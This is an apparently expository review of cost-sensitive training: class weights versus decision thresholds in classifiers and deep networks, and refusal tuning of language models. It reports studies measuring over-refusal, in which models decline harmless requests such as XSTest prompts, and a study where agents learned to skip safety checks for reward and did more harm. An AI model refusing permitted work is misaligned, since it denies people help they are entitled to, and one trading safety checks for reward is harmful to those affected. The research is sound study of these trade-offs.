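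Bach and colleagues also proved that when one error is far worse than the other, the training ratio should usually be less extreme than the true one. The proof covers linear classifiers with unlimited data, two particular losses, and classes made of bell-shaped clusters. Training losses only approximate the real cost of an error, and the mismatch grows at extreme ratios. In some populations, training at an extreme ratio produces a classifier that is worse than treating every case alike. In one simulated dataset where a false positive was 14 times as bad as a false negative, cross-validation selected a training ratio of about 7.

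A training weight is therefore better treated as a setting to tune than as a measure of the costs. The operator can try several weights, choose a threshold for each based on the costs or the permitted false-positive rate, and keep the weight and threshold that perform best on fresh data.

### Later methods for low false-positive rates

In *Asymmetric Gradient Boosting with Application to Spam Filtering*, He and Thiesson (2007) present Boosting with Different Costs, a method that assigns the two classes different costs during training to suit problems that require a low false-positive rate. They report that it outperformed the leading methods of the time on a large collection of email.

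This seems to conflict with the boosting benchmark of Nikolaou and colleagues, where ordinary AdaBoost with calibrated scores and a suitable threshold did as well as the asymmetric variants. But that benchmark measured average costs on balanced datasets, most of them unrelated to text, and a method could improve results at very low false-positive rates without improving them on average. *Asymmetric support vector machines* (2008) pursued the same goal with a support vector machine, building the user's tolerance for false positives into its training.

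Recent work often trains models to maximize the partial area under the ROC curve, which counts only the part of the curve within a chosen range of false-positive rates. At low rates, this area measures how often a positive case outranks the highest-scoring negative cases. A model can rank cases well overall but poorly in the range the operator needs. The invented chemistry classifier from the first section has a full area of 0.89, but when compared with only the 21 harmless requests that score 60% or more, a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher just 49% of the time, counting ties as half.

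*Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications* (2025) applies this idea to a detector that should miss almost no anomalies. In each round of training, the loss includes all the anomalies but only the normal cases that are hardest to tell apart from them. The Hotmail specialist was also trained without the easy negatives, but it left out the hardest positives too. The partial area is hard to optimize directly, so training uses approximations, which *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025) aims to make more accurate.

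*Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) presents a method that needs no labelled negatives. It would suit a mail service whose users report some spam and leave the rest unlabelled. The method performed well on ten real-world datasets against several alternatives, including methods that maximize the full area under the curve. An operator could set a threshold on those methods' scores at any false-positive rate, so the comparison is some evidence that training for the relevant part of the curve gives a benefit that setting a threshold cannot.

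## Experiments with cost-weighted training of deep networks

A linear spam filter cannot get every training message right, and class weights help determine which ones it gets wrong. A deep network is often flexible enough to fit its whole training set, so it does not have to accept errors on one class to avoid errors on the other. In experiments with such networks, class weights have sometimes had no lasting effect and sometimes made results worse.

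### Class weights that fade

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They tried 17 settings of the class weights, from cats counting 256 times as much as dogs to the reverse, with nine random starting points for each setting. They recorded the share of test images that each network labelled as dogs.

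Early in training, the share followed the weights, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it had no clear relation to them. By then the weights also had little effect on how the networks labeled individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, while networks that differed only in their starting point agreed 78% of the time. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine starting points before comparing the weights, which favors the first figure.

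BERT, an early language model, showed the same pattern when trained to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the most extreme weights its decisions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Class weights can therefore still affect a model trained for the usual number of epochs.

Cats and dogs may be different enough for a perfect classifier to ignore the weights, so Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. Every picture then had at least a 5% chance of being labeled "dog", and an ideal learner that weighted dogs 256 times as heavily as cats would have called every picture a dog. The networks fitted the flipped labels instead, and the weights still had little effect.

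Discarding training examples from one class did have a lasting effect. The networks assigned more test images to the larger class, and weighting the smaller class to compensate did not undo this. Weighting and resampling are equivalent for an ideal learner, but they were not for these networks.

### Why separable data cancel the weights

A case with two training examples shows how the effect disappears. Put a harmless example at 0 and a harmful one at 1 on a line. The model's raw score at position $x$ is $s(x-b)$, where $b$ is the boundary and $s$ is the steepness of the score. Once both examples are well inside the correct side, the logarithmic loss is nearly exponential. If the harmful example has a weight of $w$, training minimizes approximately

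$$w\,e^{-s(1-b)} + e^{-sb}$$

For a given steepness, the best boundary is

$$b = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\ln w}{2s}$$

With a weight of 256, the boundary is at 0.22 when $s$ is 10 and at 0.47 when $s$ is 100. Training keeps increasing $s$ because a steeper score always reduces the loss on examples that the model already gets right. The boundary therefore moves towards the midpoint, whatever the weight. A support vector machine would also put the boundary at the midpoint when there are no training errors to penalize.

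If this explanation is right, regularization that limits the steepness should preserve the weights' effect. L2 regularization limits the steepness by penalizing large parameters. When Byrd and Lipton added it, the weights still influenced the networks' decisions after 1,000 epochs. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, does not limit the steepness and did not preserve the effect. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the effect in one type of network, but Byrd and Lipton could not determine why.

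But L2 regularization makes the effect of the weights depend on the strength of the penalty as well as on the cost ratio. A developer who trains with a weight of 20 therefore has no reason to expect decisions that suit a cost ratio of 20.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved much of this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For a linear model on separable data, the boundary approaches the same limit under any bounded weights. The remaining distance shrinks very slowly, in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of training steps. Convergence is faster if the weights emphasize the examples closest to the final boundary, but a class weight does not do this because it applies equally to easy and hard examples of a class.

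If a linear model cannot separate the data, the cost weights permanently shift the boundary where examples overlap. For neural networks, Xu and colleagues prove that the margin (the scaled distance from the boundary to the nearest training example) approaches the same maximum whatever the cost weights. Their proof assumes a network without bias terms, a very weak penalty on the parameters, and data that the network can separate. Early stopping and strong L2 penalties break these conditions and let the cost weights keep their influence. They warn that this may not improve results on new data, because it also changes the margins.

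Vo (2025) partly reproduced these results in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeating the cat and dog experiment with weights of up to 128 to 1 and three starting points. Differences in results between the weights disappeared by about epoch 230. L2 regularization again preserved some of these differences, but dropout did not. When one class had up to 16 times as many training images as the other, however, weighting did not correct the imbalance even with L2 regularization. Vo suspects the varying training set sizes may be responsible and calls for more experiments.

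Weighting helped in Vo's experiments on imbalanced, two-dimensional artificial data. Without it, the network sometimes assigned the same label to every point in the plane, even after thousands of epochs. Such a network has not yet separated its training data, so the results may reflect the early phase of training, when weights are expected to matter.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied that phase with four handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 of training, common from rare by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, its progress on all these distinctions was balanced by step 70.

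They explain this with a simplified network trained on squared error. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, the delay between learning the first and last distinctions is $\sqrt{R}-1$ times the time taken to learn the first. At a ratio of 100, the last distinction takes ten times as long to learn as the first. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency keeps this factor below 0.42 at any ratio. The weighted and unweighted networks reach the same final state, so weighting helps only if training stops before then.

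The fading effect of cost weights makes decision-time adjustment more attractive, because a threshold set after training keeps its effect. The threshold can still give poor decisions if the network has trained until its scores are all close to 0 or 1. Those scores need to be recalibrated before the threshold formula is applied.

### X-rays and photographs weighted 99 to 1

Those experiments mostly compared weighted networks with each other or with an unweighted network at its default setting. In *Misaligned by Design*, the economists Autor, Caplin, Martin and Marx compared weighted training with decision-time adjustment, which theory recommends.

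The economists' main task was to diagnose chest X-rays. They took 91,324 images with a single label, either one of 14 conditions or "no finding", and trained a 121-layer network on 70% of them. One version counted pneumonia 99 times as much as every other class during training. The other was trained without weights, and the economists then multiplied each class's probability by its weight and rescaled the results to add up to 1. They also tried this with three other conditions. For a second task, they used a vision transformer, a different type of network, on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. They put the weight on the hardest class in each dataset, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

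They trained every version five times. For each version, the table gives the average of the five runs' best results on the test images. Weighted loss (lower is better) is the logarithmic loss with the chosen class counted 99 times. Utility (higher is better) scores correct classifications with the same weights.

| Class with a weight of 99 | Share of training images | Loss, weighted training | Loss, corrected afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, corrected afterwards |
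|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration (hazy lung tissue) | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

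Correcting the probabilities after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every task, even though the weighted networks were trained on that loss. For pneumonia, the average loss was 7% lower, and the corrected network had the lower loss at every epoch of every run. In every task except infiltration, the worst corrected run had a lower loss than the best weighted run. For infiltration, the average difference was only 1.4%, and the losses of the two methods' runs overlapped.

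The differences in utility are smaller than those in loss, and there is none for cardiomegaly or infiltration. Any change in a probability affects the loss, but utility changes only when the network's top choice changes. For someone who acts only on the classifications, the case against weighted training is therefore much weaker than it appears from the losses.

The pneumonia result for utility also comes from few patients. The test set held a fifth of the images, so it should contain about 55 cases of pneumonia. Five training runs show how much the result varies with the starting point, but all five used the same patients, so another test set might give a noticeably different gap. The economists acknowledge that utility depends heavily on single images of a rare, heavily weighted class.

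These networks chose among at least ten classes, whereas most guard models choose between two. Three of the four economists had earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found a similar difference that was statistically significant but small in practical terms. That fits the nine-dataset comparison, in which a weighted network with a threshold of one half nearly matched an ordinary network with a threshold for each case.

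### Does weighting reduce the reward for learning?

The economists' explanation is that weighting correctly adjusts how the network chooses between classes but provides too little reward for learning to tell them apart. The reward for learning something is how much it reduces the training loss.

For two classes, let $p$ be the probability of pneumonia in a group of patients whom the network cannot yet tell apart, and $w$ the weight on pneumonia. Let $V(p)$ be the group's average weighted loss when the network gives it the best output, which follows from the weighting formula.

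Suppose the network then discovers a feature that splits the group into a safer half and a riskier half. Its loss falls from $V(p)$ to the average of $V$ over the two halves. The fall is larger where $V$ is more sharply curved. Differentiating twice gives the size of the curvature:

$$\lvert V''(p)\rvert = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} \times \frac{w}{1+(w-1)p}$$

The first factor is the curvature without weights, and the second is the effect of weighting. With a weight of 99, the second factor is 99 when $p$ is close to zero, 50 at 1%, 2 at 50% and 1 when $p$ is close to 100%. Only the relative sizes matter, because multiplying every weight by a constant is much like changing the learning rate, which developers adjust anyway. Compared with unweighted training, weighting therefore makes a small distinction among patients at 50% risk about 25 times less valuable relative to one among patients at 1% risk.

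For example, suppose a group with an average risk of 50% consists of patients at 25% and patients at 75%. Learning to distinguish them removes 19% of the group's unweighted loss but only 10% of its weighted loss. The weighted network already outputs 99% for everyone in the group. If it distinguished them, it would output 97% for the lower-risk patients and 99.7% for the higher-risk ones, which hardly changes the loss.

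The algebra is right, but it does not show that the network learns the wrong things. At a cost ratio of 99, a doctor should make the same decision for a patient at 25% risk as for one at 75%. The useful distinctions are those around the 1% threshold, and learning them lowers the training loss relatively more when errors are weighted. Explaining worse results requires a further step, perhaps that networks learn the fine distinctions near the threshold by first learning coarser ones. The economists say they see weighting as distorting the surface that gradient descent follows, but they did not test which distinctions the networks learned.

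They also name an exception, which is that weighted training could conceivably be the better choice where initial learning is very easy, because weighting increases the reward for learning when probabilities are extreme. According to the formula, this applies to probabilities near zero when the weight is on the positive class. Pneumonia appears in only 0.3% of the images, so most of the network's estimates should be near zero from the start, yet weighted training still did worse. It also did worse on CIFAR-10, which is very easy for a large pretrained network. Neither result supports the exception, and the pneumonia result also poses a problem for the main argument.

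### Other explanations for the X-ray result

Weighting also reduces the effective number of training examples. If a few examples carry most of the weight, an average over all of them is about as noisy as an unweighted average over a smaller sample of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A weight of 99 reduces the effective sample to about 6% of the training images for pneumonia, 4% for cardiomegaly, 5% for pneumothorax and 12% for infiltration. Weighted training did the least harm on infiltration, as expected if the harm comes from a smaller effective sample. But the effective sample for cats is also 12%, and there the correction reduced the loss by 27%, the largest reduction in the table. A smaller effective sample may explain some of the difference between the X-ray tasks, but it does not explain the pattern across all six tasks.

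Noisy training steps are another possible explanation for the worse results of weighted training. The X-ray network updated its parameters after every 16 images, and only about one batch in 21 would contain a case of pneumonia. In that batch, the pneumonia image would carry about 87% of the weight. The CIFAR networks used batches of 512, with about 51 cats in each, so any one image had much less influence. Weighted training did worse there too, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. Varying the batch size within one task would be a better test.

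The economists addressed two simpler explanations. They scaled the weights so that a network that predicted only from class frequencies would start with the same loss under both methods, so a difference in the size of training steps is an unlikely cause. They also trained the X-ray networks for 40 epochs and found the best results within the first ten, so the weighted networks had trained long enough.

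They also consider a result from regression theory that an unweighted estimate is more precise than a weighted one when all observations are equally noisy. They object that unweighted training should then do better even if the network's probabilities are left uncorrected. In their experiments, weighted training did significantly better than the uncorrected network on both the weighted loss and utility. As in the nine-dataset comparison, weighted training is therefore the better choice if nobody will apply the costs afterwards. But this result does not refute the precision explanation, because the uncorrected network estimates the ordinary probabilities and the weighted loss rewards different ones. The network could therefore score worse even if its estimates were more precise.

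A more serious gap is that the economists did not recalibrate the weighted network's outputs, which may have been poorly scaled even if the network had learned just as much about pneumonia. The comparison therefore does not separate the calibration part of the loss from the grouping part. Recalibrating both networks on fresh data, or comparing their ROC curves, would show whether weighting had reduced what the network learned. Until someone does that, the experiments are good evidence for applying the costs after training but weak evidence for the economists' explanation.

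### Features or the final cut

A network's last layer turns its features (the embedding, in the earlier hate-speech experiments) into a score for each class. Researchers can train the last layer separately from the rest of the network to test whether weighting changes the features or only the final decision. Most of these experiments use long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many examples and most have few, and measure accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each class. This is equivalent to giving errors on each class a cost inversely proportional to how common the class is.

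*Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) used ImageNet-LT, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each. In the table below, balanced sampling means drawing every class equally often. Rare classes are those with fewer than 20 training images.

| How the network learned its features | How it learned its last layer | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rare classes |
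|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Together with the features | 44.4% | 7.7% |
| Balanced sampling | Together with the features | 45.1% | 15.5% |
| Gradual change from ordinary to balanced | Together with the features | 47.2% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary sampling | Retrained with balanced sampling | 49.5% | 27.0% |

The best result came from learning the features without any correction and then retraining the last layer on balanced samples. Retraining the whole network in the second stage reached only 46.3%, or 48.8% with a lower learning rate. Among the sampling methods Kang and colleagues compared, ordinary sampling gave the best features overall. Balanced sampling therefore improved the last layer but mostly made the features worse.

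Kang and colleagues did about as well without retraining the last layer. In a network trained on ordinary samples, that layer tends to have larger parameters for common classes, which favours those classes. They divided each class's parameters by a power of their overall size and chose the power by experiment. This gave 49.4% accuracy on ImageNet-LT. On Places-LT, a collection of scenes, it raised accuracy from 30.2% to 37.9%, compared with 36.7% for retraining the last layer. The method is a decision-time adjustment, but unlike moving a threshold, it can also rotate the boundaries between classes because it rescales them by different amounts.

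The pattern also held for text in a similar experiment in *The Devil is the Classifier* (2020), where the task was to identify the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence. Weighted or balanced training of the last layer always beat ordinary training on the same features. But it consistently produced worse features than ordinary training did when the last layer was trained by the same method.

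Logit adjustment allows a closer comparison, because the same correction can go into the training loss or wait until afterwards. A logit is the raw value that a network computes for a class before converting it into a probability. Menon (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, derives both versions. If $f_y$ is the logit for class $y$ and $\pi_y$ is the class's share of the training data, the version applied after training picks the class with the highest value of

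$$f_y - \ln \pi_y$$

The other version adds $\ln\pi_y$ to each logit during training but not at prediction time, so the network has to learn logits that already include the correction. With two classes and a cost ratio of 20, the equivalent adjustment after training adds $\ln 20$, or about 3, to the logit for "harmful". This is the same as lowering the threshold from 50% to 4.8%.

Like Elkan's base-rate theorem, both versions assume that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this assumption for rare classes, because a handful of examples may not represent the variety in later data. A guard model trained on a few examples of a rare kind of attack would have the same problem.

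Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues combined logit adjustment in the loss with retraining of the last layer (*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, 2026). The table gives their results, averaged over three runs, on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest.

| Training method | All classes | Common classes | Rare classes |
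|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 65.9% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary, then last layer retrained | 39.6% | 64.7% | 14.8% |
| Logit adjustment in the loss | 40.7% | 61.9% | 19.9% |
| Logit adjustment in the loss, then last layer retrained | 41.1% | 57.2% | 25.1% |

Adjusting the logits during training did slightly better than ordinary training followed by a new last layer, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The comparison also lacks an ordinarily trained network with its logits adjusted afterwards, so it does not show whether adjusting them during training improved the features.

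In the last row, retraining raised accuracy on rare classes by about five points and lowered it on common classes by nearly as much. Terven and colleagues attribute the gain to fairer training of the last layer. A simpler explanation is that they corrected for class frequency twice, by drawing the classes equally often and keeping the logit adjustment in the loss. A larger adjustment after training might have produced similar gains and losses. However, overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points on the version of CIFAR-10 with the same imbalance, so retraining may sometimes do more than shift errors between rare and common classes.

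The best weight for a last layer depends on how well the features separate the classes. In a theoretical analysis, *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds that a weighted last layer does much better than an unweighted one when the separation is mild. When the separation is large, it does worse because the weights overcorrect. A weight that suited one network may therefore be too strong for another whose features separate the classes better.

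Retraining only the last layer takes far less time than retraining the whole network. Terven and colleagues needed about 7% to 9% of the original training time on their two large datasets, and a few minutes on the CIFAR datasets. A developer whose error costs change can therefore keep the features, fit a new last layer with the new weights, and use fresh data to compare the result with the old network at a new threshold.

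## Fine-tuning experiments on refusals in language models

The image classifiers in the previous section chose among fixed labels, so a developer could give one label more weight. A chatbot writes text, and refusal tuning usually has no single number for the cost of an error. Developers instead choose how many training examples are refusals, how many are contrast data (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones), and how much to reward each kind of response. All these choices affect how readily the model refuses. Contrast data also seem to help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which moving a threshold cannot do.

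### How a training mix sets a cost ratio

Suppose a model earns 1 for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and 0 for either mistake, so the rewards treat the two errors alike. If half the training prompts are harmful, compared with 1% of the requests in use, an ideal learner will still act as if a harmful answer were 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. As in the tumour study, balancing the classes sets a cost ratio that nobody chose. In general,

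$$\text{effective cost ratio} = \text{reward ratio} \times \frac{\text{odds of harm in training}}{\text{odds of harm in use}}$$

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses unequal rewards. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing. For a sensitive prompt that the model should answer, a safe answer earns 1.5 in total and a refusal earns 0.5. An unsafe response to a harmful prompt therefore loses 1.5 and a wrong refusal loses 1, a reward ratio of 1.5. With the mix above, the effective cost ratio would be about 149, nearly all of it because of the mix.

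The formula assumes that harmful prompts look the same in training as in use, which is doubtful when developers collect unusually blatant or tricky ones. Experiments that change only the reward ratio and report both error rates seem to be rare, so most of the evidence comes from changes to the training examples.

Training on realistic frequencies can increase harm if the penalty for harm is too small. *TAP* (2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. An agent could act on a request immediately or check first, and acting immediately was dangerous in only about 10% of episodes. Acting immediately earned more reward on average, so the agents checked less often and did more harm as training continued. Harmful episodes carried between 2% and 10% of the weight in training, depending on the benchmark.

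*TAP* attributes the problem to the use of average reward. In principle, a larger penalty for harm could also fix it. If checking carries a penalty of 0.2 units and acting immediately does harm 10% of the time, checking has the lower expected penalty once the penalty for harm exceeds 2 units.

### Changing the amount of refusal training

Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023, is an early example of a chat model that refused too often. Jain and colleagues think its tuning data probably contained too many refusals. Later experiments varied the number of refusals in the tuning data.

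*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. After training on 256 bare refusals, the model complied with at most 3% of the harmful requests on either of two tests, so that rate could not fall much further. It already declined 52% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous. After training on 2,048 bare refusals, it declined 84% of the XSTest prompts, while harmful compliance fell to 1% or less.

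The wording of the examples mattered more than their number. Some versions of the training data explained what was wrong with the request without stating a refusal. After training on 512 of these examples, the model refused 25% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 68% after training on the same number of bare refusals. It complied with 2% and 4% of the requests on the two harmful tests, while the model trained on bare refusals complied with none. A developer would prefer the bare refusals only if they considered a harmful answer far worse than a needless refusal, and worse still for real traffic, where harmful requests are rare.

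In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) varied the share of harmful prompts in reinforcement learning. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. As the share rose, the model resisted more attacks, but it also refused more harmless prompts and reasoned more briefly before answering. When trained only on harmful prompts, it learned to refuse nearly everything, which earned the maximum safety score.

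Changing the share moved the model along a trade-off curve, much as changing a threshold would, but each point required a separate training run of 5 to 10 hours on four graphics processors. Two other changes improved the trade-off itself. Models that reasoned before answering did better than models trained the same way without reasoning, and mixing in ambiguous harmless prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

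When Kim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed examples, the share of harmful prompts had little effect. This resembles the way the effect of class weights fades in image networks. However, *Refuse without Refusal* also used fixed examples and found that the number of bare refusals had a large effect, so imitation training is not always insensitive to the makeup of its data.

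*TRACE* (2026) comes closest to testing a range of values for a cost setting. It trains models to resist multi-turn attacks, at a strength the developer sets. On Llama 3.1 8B, raising this setting from 0.01 to 0.2 increased refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 12.2% to 47.5% and reduced successful attacks from 31.3% to 23.6%.

If attacks and safe prompts are equally common, the stronger setting refuses about 4.6 more safe prompts for each attack it prevents. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, the figure rises to about 455, so the stronger setting is worthwhile only if the cost ratio is above 455. Both figures are too high for ordinary traffic, because XSTest prompts are meant to look dangerous and most real requests do not.

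A larger model can reduce needless refusals without any change to the training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety training on models with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, using the same data and method. With the larger model, over-refusal was 48.7% lower in relative terms, but performance on harmful requests was 3.1% worse. Some of the caution that developers attribute to their mix of training data may therefore come from a model too weak to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

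### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A harmful request contains a lot of harmless text. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents. If the only training example about filing cabinets is a refusal, the model may learn to refuse questions about them. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request, which produced questions such as how to retrieve documents from a cabinet legally.

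An uncensored version of Llama 3 8B refused 3.6% of these harmless questions before tuning and 100% after training on refusals alone. Xue and colleagues then gave refusals a weight of 0.2 in the loss and ordinary harmless requests a weight of 0.8. The model still refused 71% of the harmless questions, which looked most like harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell further, from 96% to 45%, on loose paraphrases that shared less with the original requests.

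Next, they replaced the ordinary requests with harmless requests made from the harmful training data. The table averages the results over three sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones.

| Model | Harmless training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Before tuning | 83% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | About 22,000 ordinary requests | 0.5% | 90% |
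| Llama 3 | 248 matched requests | 4% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Before tuning | 86% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | About 22,000 ordinary requests | 0.3% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 248 matched requests | 3% | 28% |

Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when the fine-tuning data included ordinary requests, but only 1% with the matched requests. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before tuning, but in their own figures the refusal rate rises from 7% to 29%. They detected refusals by looking for phrases such as an apology, so a useless answer without such a phrase counted as a successful attack.

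López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model that would refuse to write political propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. They tested pairs of requests on the same topic. In one pair, the model should answer a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy but refuse to argue that the agency's enforcement of that policy was malicious.

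One experiment fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on about 32,000 harmful political prompts, with and without about 5,000 harmless requests from pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The test set had 1,539 new pairs. Adding the harmless requests to the training data cut refusals of harmless test requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%. That is 443 fewer wrong refusals and 64 more answers to harmful requests.

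A less cautious model would also make fewer wrong refusals, so these figures alone do not show that the model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If a developer made the model trained with the pairs refuse a random 30% of the requests it would have answered, it would refuse 32.9% of the harmless requests and 91.4% of the harmful ones, almost exactly like the model trained without the pairs. Selecting the extra refusals with any score better than chance would catch more harmful requests at the same rate of wrong refusals. The pairs therefore appear to have improved the trade-off between the two kinds of error. The same calculation for Llama 3 in the table above gives a similar result, with 99.4% of harmful requests refused instead of 99.5%.

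The source of the answers also matters. López-Ávila and colleagues compared answers from an outside dataset with the model's own answers, which a checker had verified. In one comparison, using the model's own answers reduced refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest increase in unsafe responses. The datasets differed in both authorship and checking, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

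### A model with a refusal threshold

Most of these experiments compare models at a single operating point each. With the refusal marker that Jain and colleagues introduced, researchers can vary the training data and the refusal threshold separately.

The fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B combined a large set of ordinary conversations with CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline. CoCoNot supplied about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples. Unless an operator sets a threshold, the model picks the refusal marker or the answer marker at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

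The test had 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 similar ones to answer. Only one of CoCoNot's five categories concerns safety. The others cover incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, tasks the model cannot do, and requests that treat the model as a person. So a "positive" here is any request the model should refuse, harmful or not. A larger language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on about 91% of a sample of 150.

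Jain and colleagues report the share of contrast requests refused and the F1 score. The F1 score combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of requests needing refusal that the model refused, and a perfect score is 1. The counts in the table follow from those two figures. In the cost calculations, each wrong refusal counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 1 or 20.

| CoCoNot data in training | Markers | Threshold | Correct refusals (of 1,000) | Wrong refusals (of 379) | F1 | Cost at a ratio of 1 | Cost at a ratio of 20 |
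|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 477 | 5 | 0.644 | 528 | 10,465 |
| Refusals | None | None | 917 | 121 | 0.900 | 204 | 1,781 |
| Refusals | Refuse or answer | None | 947 | 125 | 0.914 | 178 | 1,185 |
| Refusals and contrast | None | None | 907 | 69 | 0.918 | 162 | 1,929 |
| Refusals and contrast | Refuse or answer | None | 931 | 50 | 0.940 | 119 | 1,430 |
| Refusals and contrast | Refuse or answer | 0.1 | 960 | 86 | 0.938 | 126 | 886 |
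| Refusals and contrast | One for each category | None | 917 | 44 | 0.935 | 127 | 1,704 |
| Refusals and contrast | One for each category | 0.1 for two categories | 938 | 45 | 0.946 | 107 | 1,285 |

Without a threshold, contrast data made the model with markers refuse less often. Wrong refusals fell from 125 to 50, but correct refusals also fell, from 947 to 931. At a cost ratio of 20, the contrast data seem to have done harm, because the cost rose from 1,185 to 1,430.

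Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reverses that conclusion. The model trained with contrast data then makes 960 correct refusals and 86 wrong ones, which is more correct refusals and fewer wrong ones than the model trained without contrast data. Training made the model better at telling the requests apart, and the lower threshold made it as cautious as the operator's error costs required. A developer who compared the two models only at their default settings could have rejected the better one.

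The F1 score does not reflect this, because it counts a wrong refusal and a wrong answer equally. The threshold of 0.1 slightly lowered the model's F1 score, but at a cost ratio of 20 it reduced the cost by more than a third.

The markers also helped without a threshold, raising F1 from 0.918 to 0.940. The gain was similar with Llama 3.1, but with Mistral F1 rose only from 0.936 to 0.939. Jain and colleagues suspect that how much the markers help depends on the model and the training settings.

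Separate markers for the five categories let an operator adjust refusals in each category separately. Blocking one marker mostly reduced refusals in its own category. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person, many of which also fit another category. Applying a threshold of 0.1 to two categories raised the refusal rate from 85% to 90% for requests that treat the model as a person and from 86% to 94% for questions with no definite answer. Wrong refusals hardly changed. The researchers chose these thresholds using the test requests, so the improvement in F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 is probably slightly overstated.

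Markers do not fully control refusals. Out of about 1,370 responses, the model answered 29 times after producing the refusal marker and refused 46 times after producing the answer marker. On XSTest, the model with markers refused 90.5% of unsafe prompts and 16.4% of safe ones. With the refusal marker switched off, it still refused 63.5% of unsafe prompts and 5.6% of safe ones. An operator who wanted to remove refusals altogether would have to retrain the model.

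### How far trained refusals spread

Refusals can spread to requests that the training examples never covered. Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline questions that depend on the current date or on recent events. After training on 2,000 such refusals without contrast data, the model refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from about 0%, and about 50% of requests in CoCoNot's other categories, up from about 40%. Even 200 refusals had a noticeable effect. Adding 2,000 answerable questions about dated events as contrast data stopped the spread.

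The political experiment produced a much larger effect. In the version with the fewest unsafe responses, López-Ávila and colleagues trained the model only on refusals of harmful political prompts. Refusals of such prompts rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. The average rate of unsafe responses on three general tests of harmful requests also fell, from 26.3% to 0.14%. But the model refused 74% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 2%.

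Much of the apparent transfer may therefore be a general tendency to refuse. ThinkSafe, an earlier method, trained the same model on a broad range of harmful prompts. The resulting model gave unsafe responses about 6% of the time on average across those three tests and refused only 1.2% of the safe prompts. With equal numbers of harmful and safe requests, the political model would be preferable only if a harmful answer were at least 13 times as bad as a needless refusal. The evaluations may differ slightly between the two studies.

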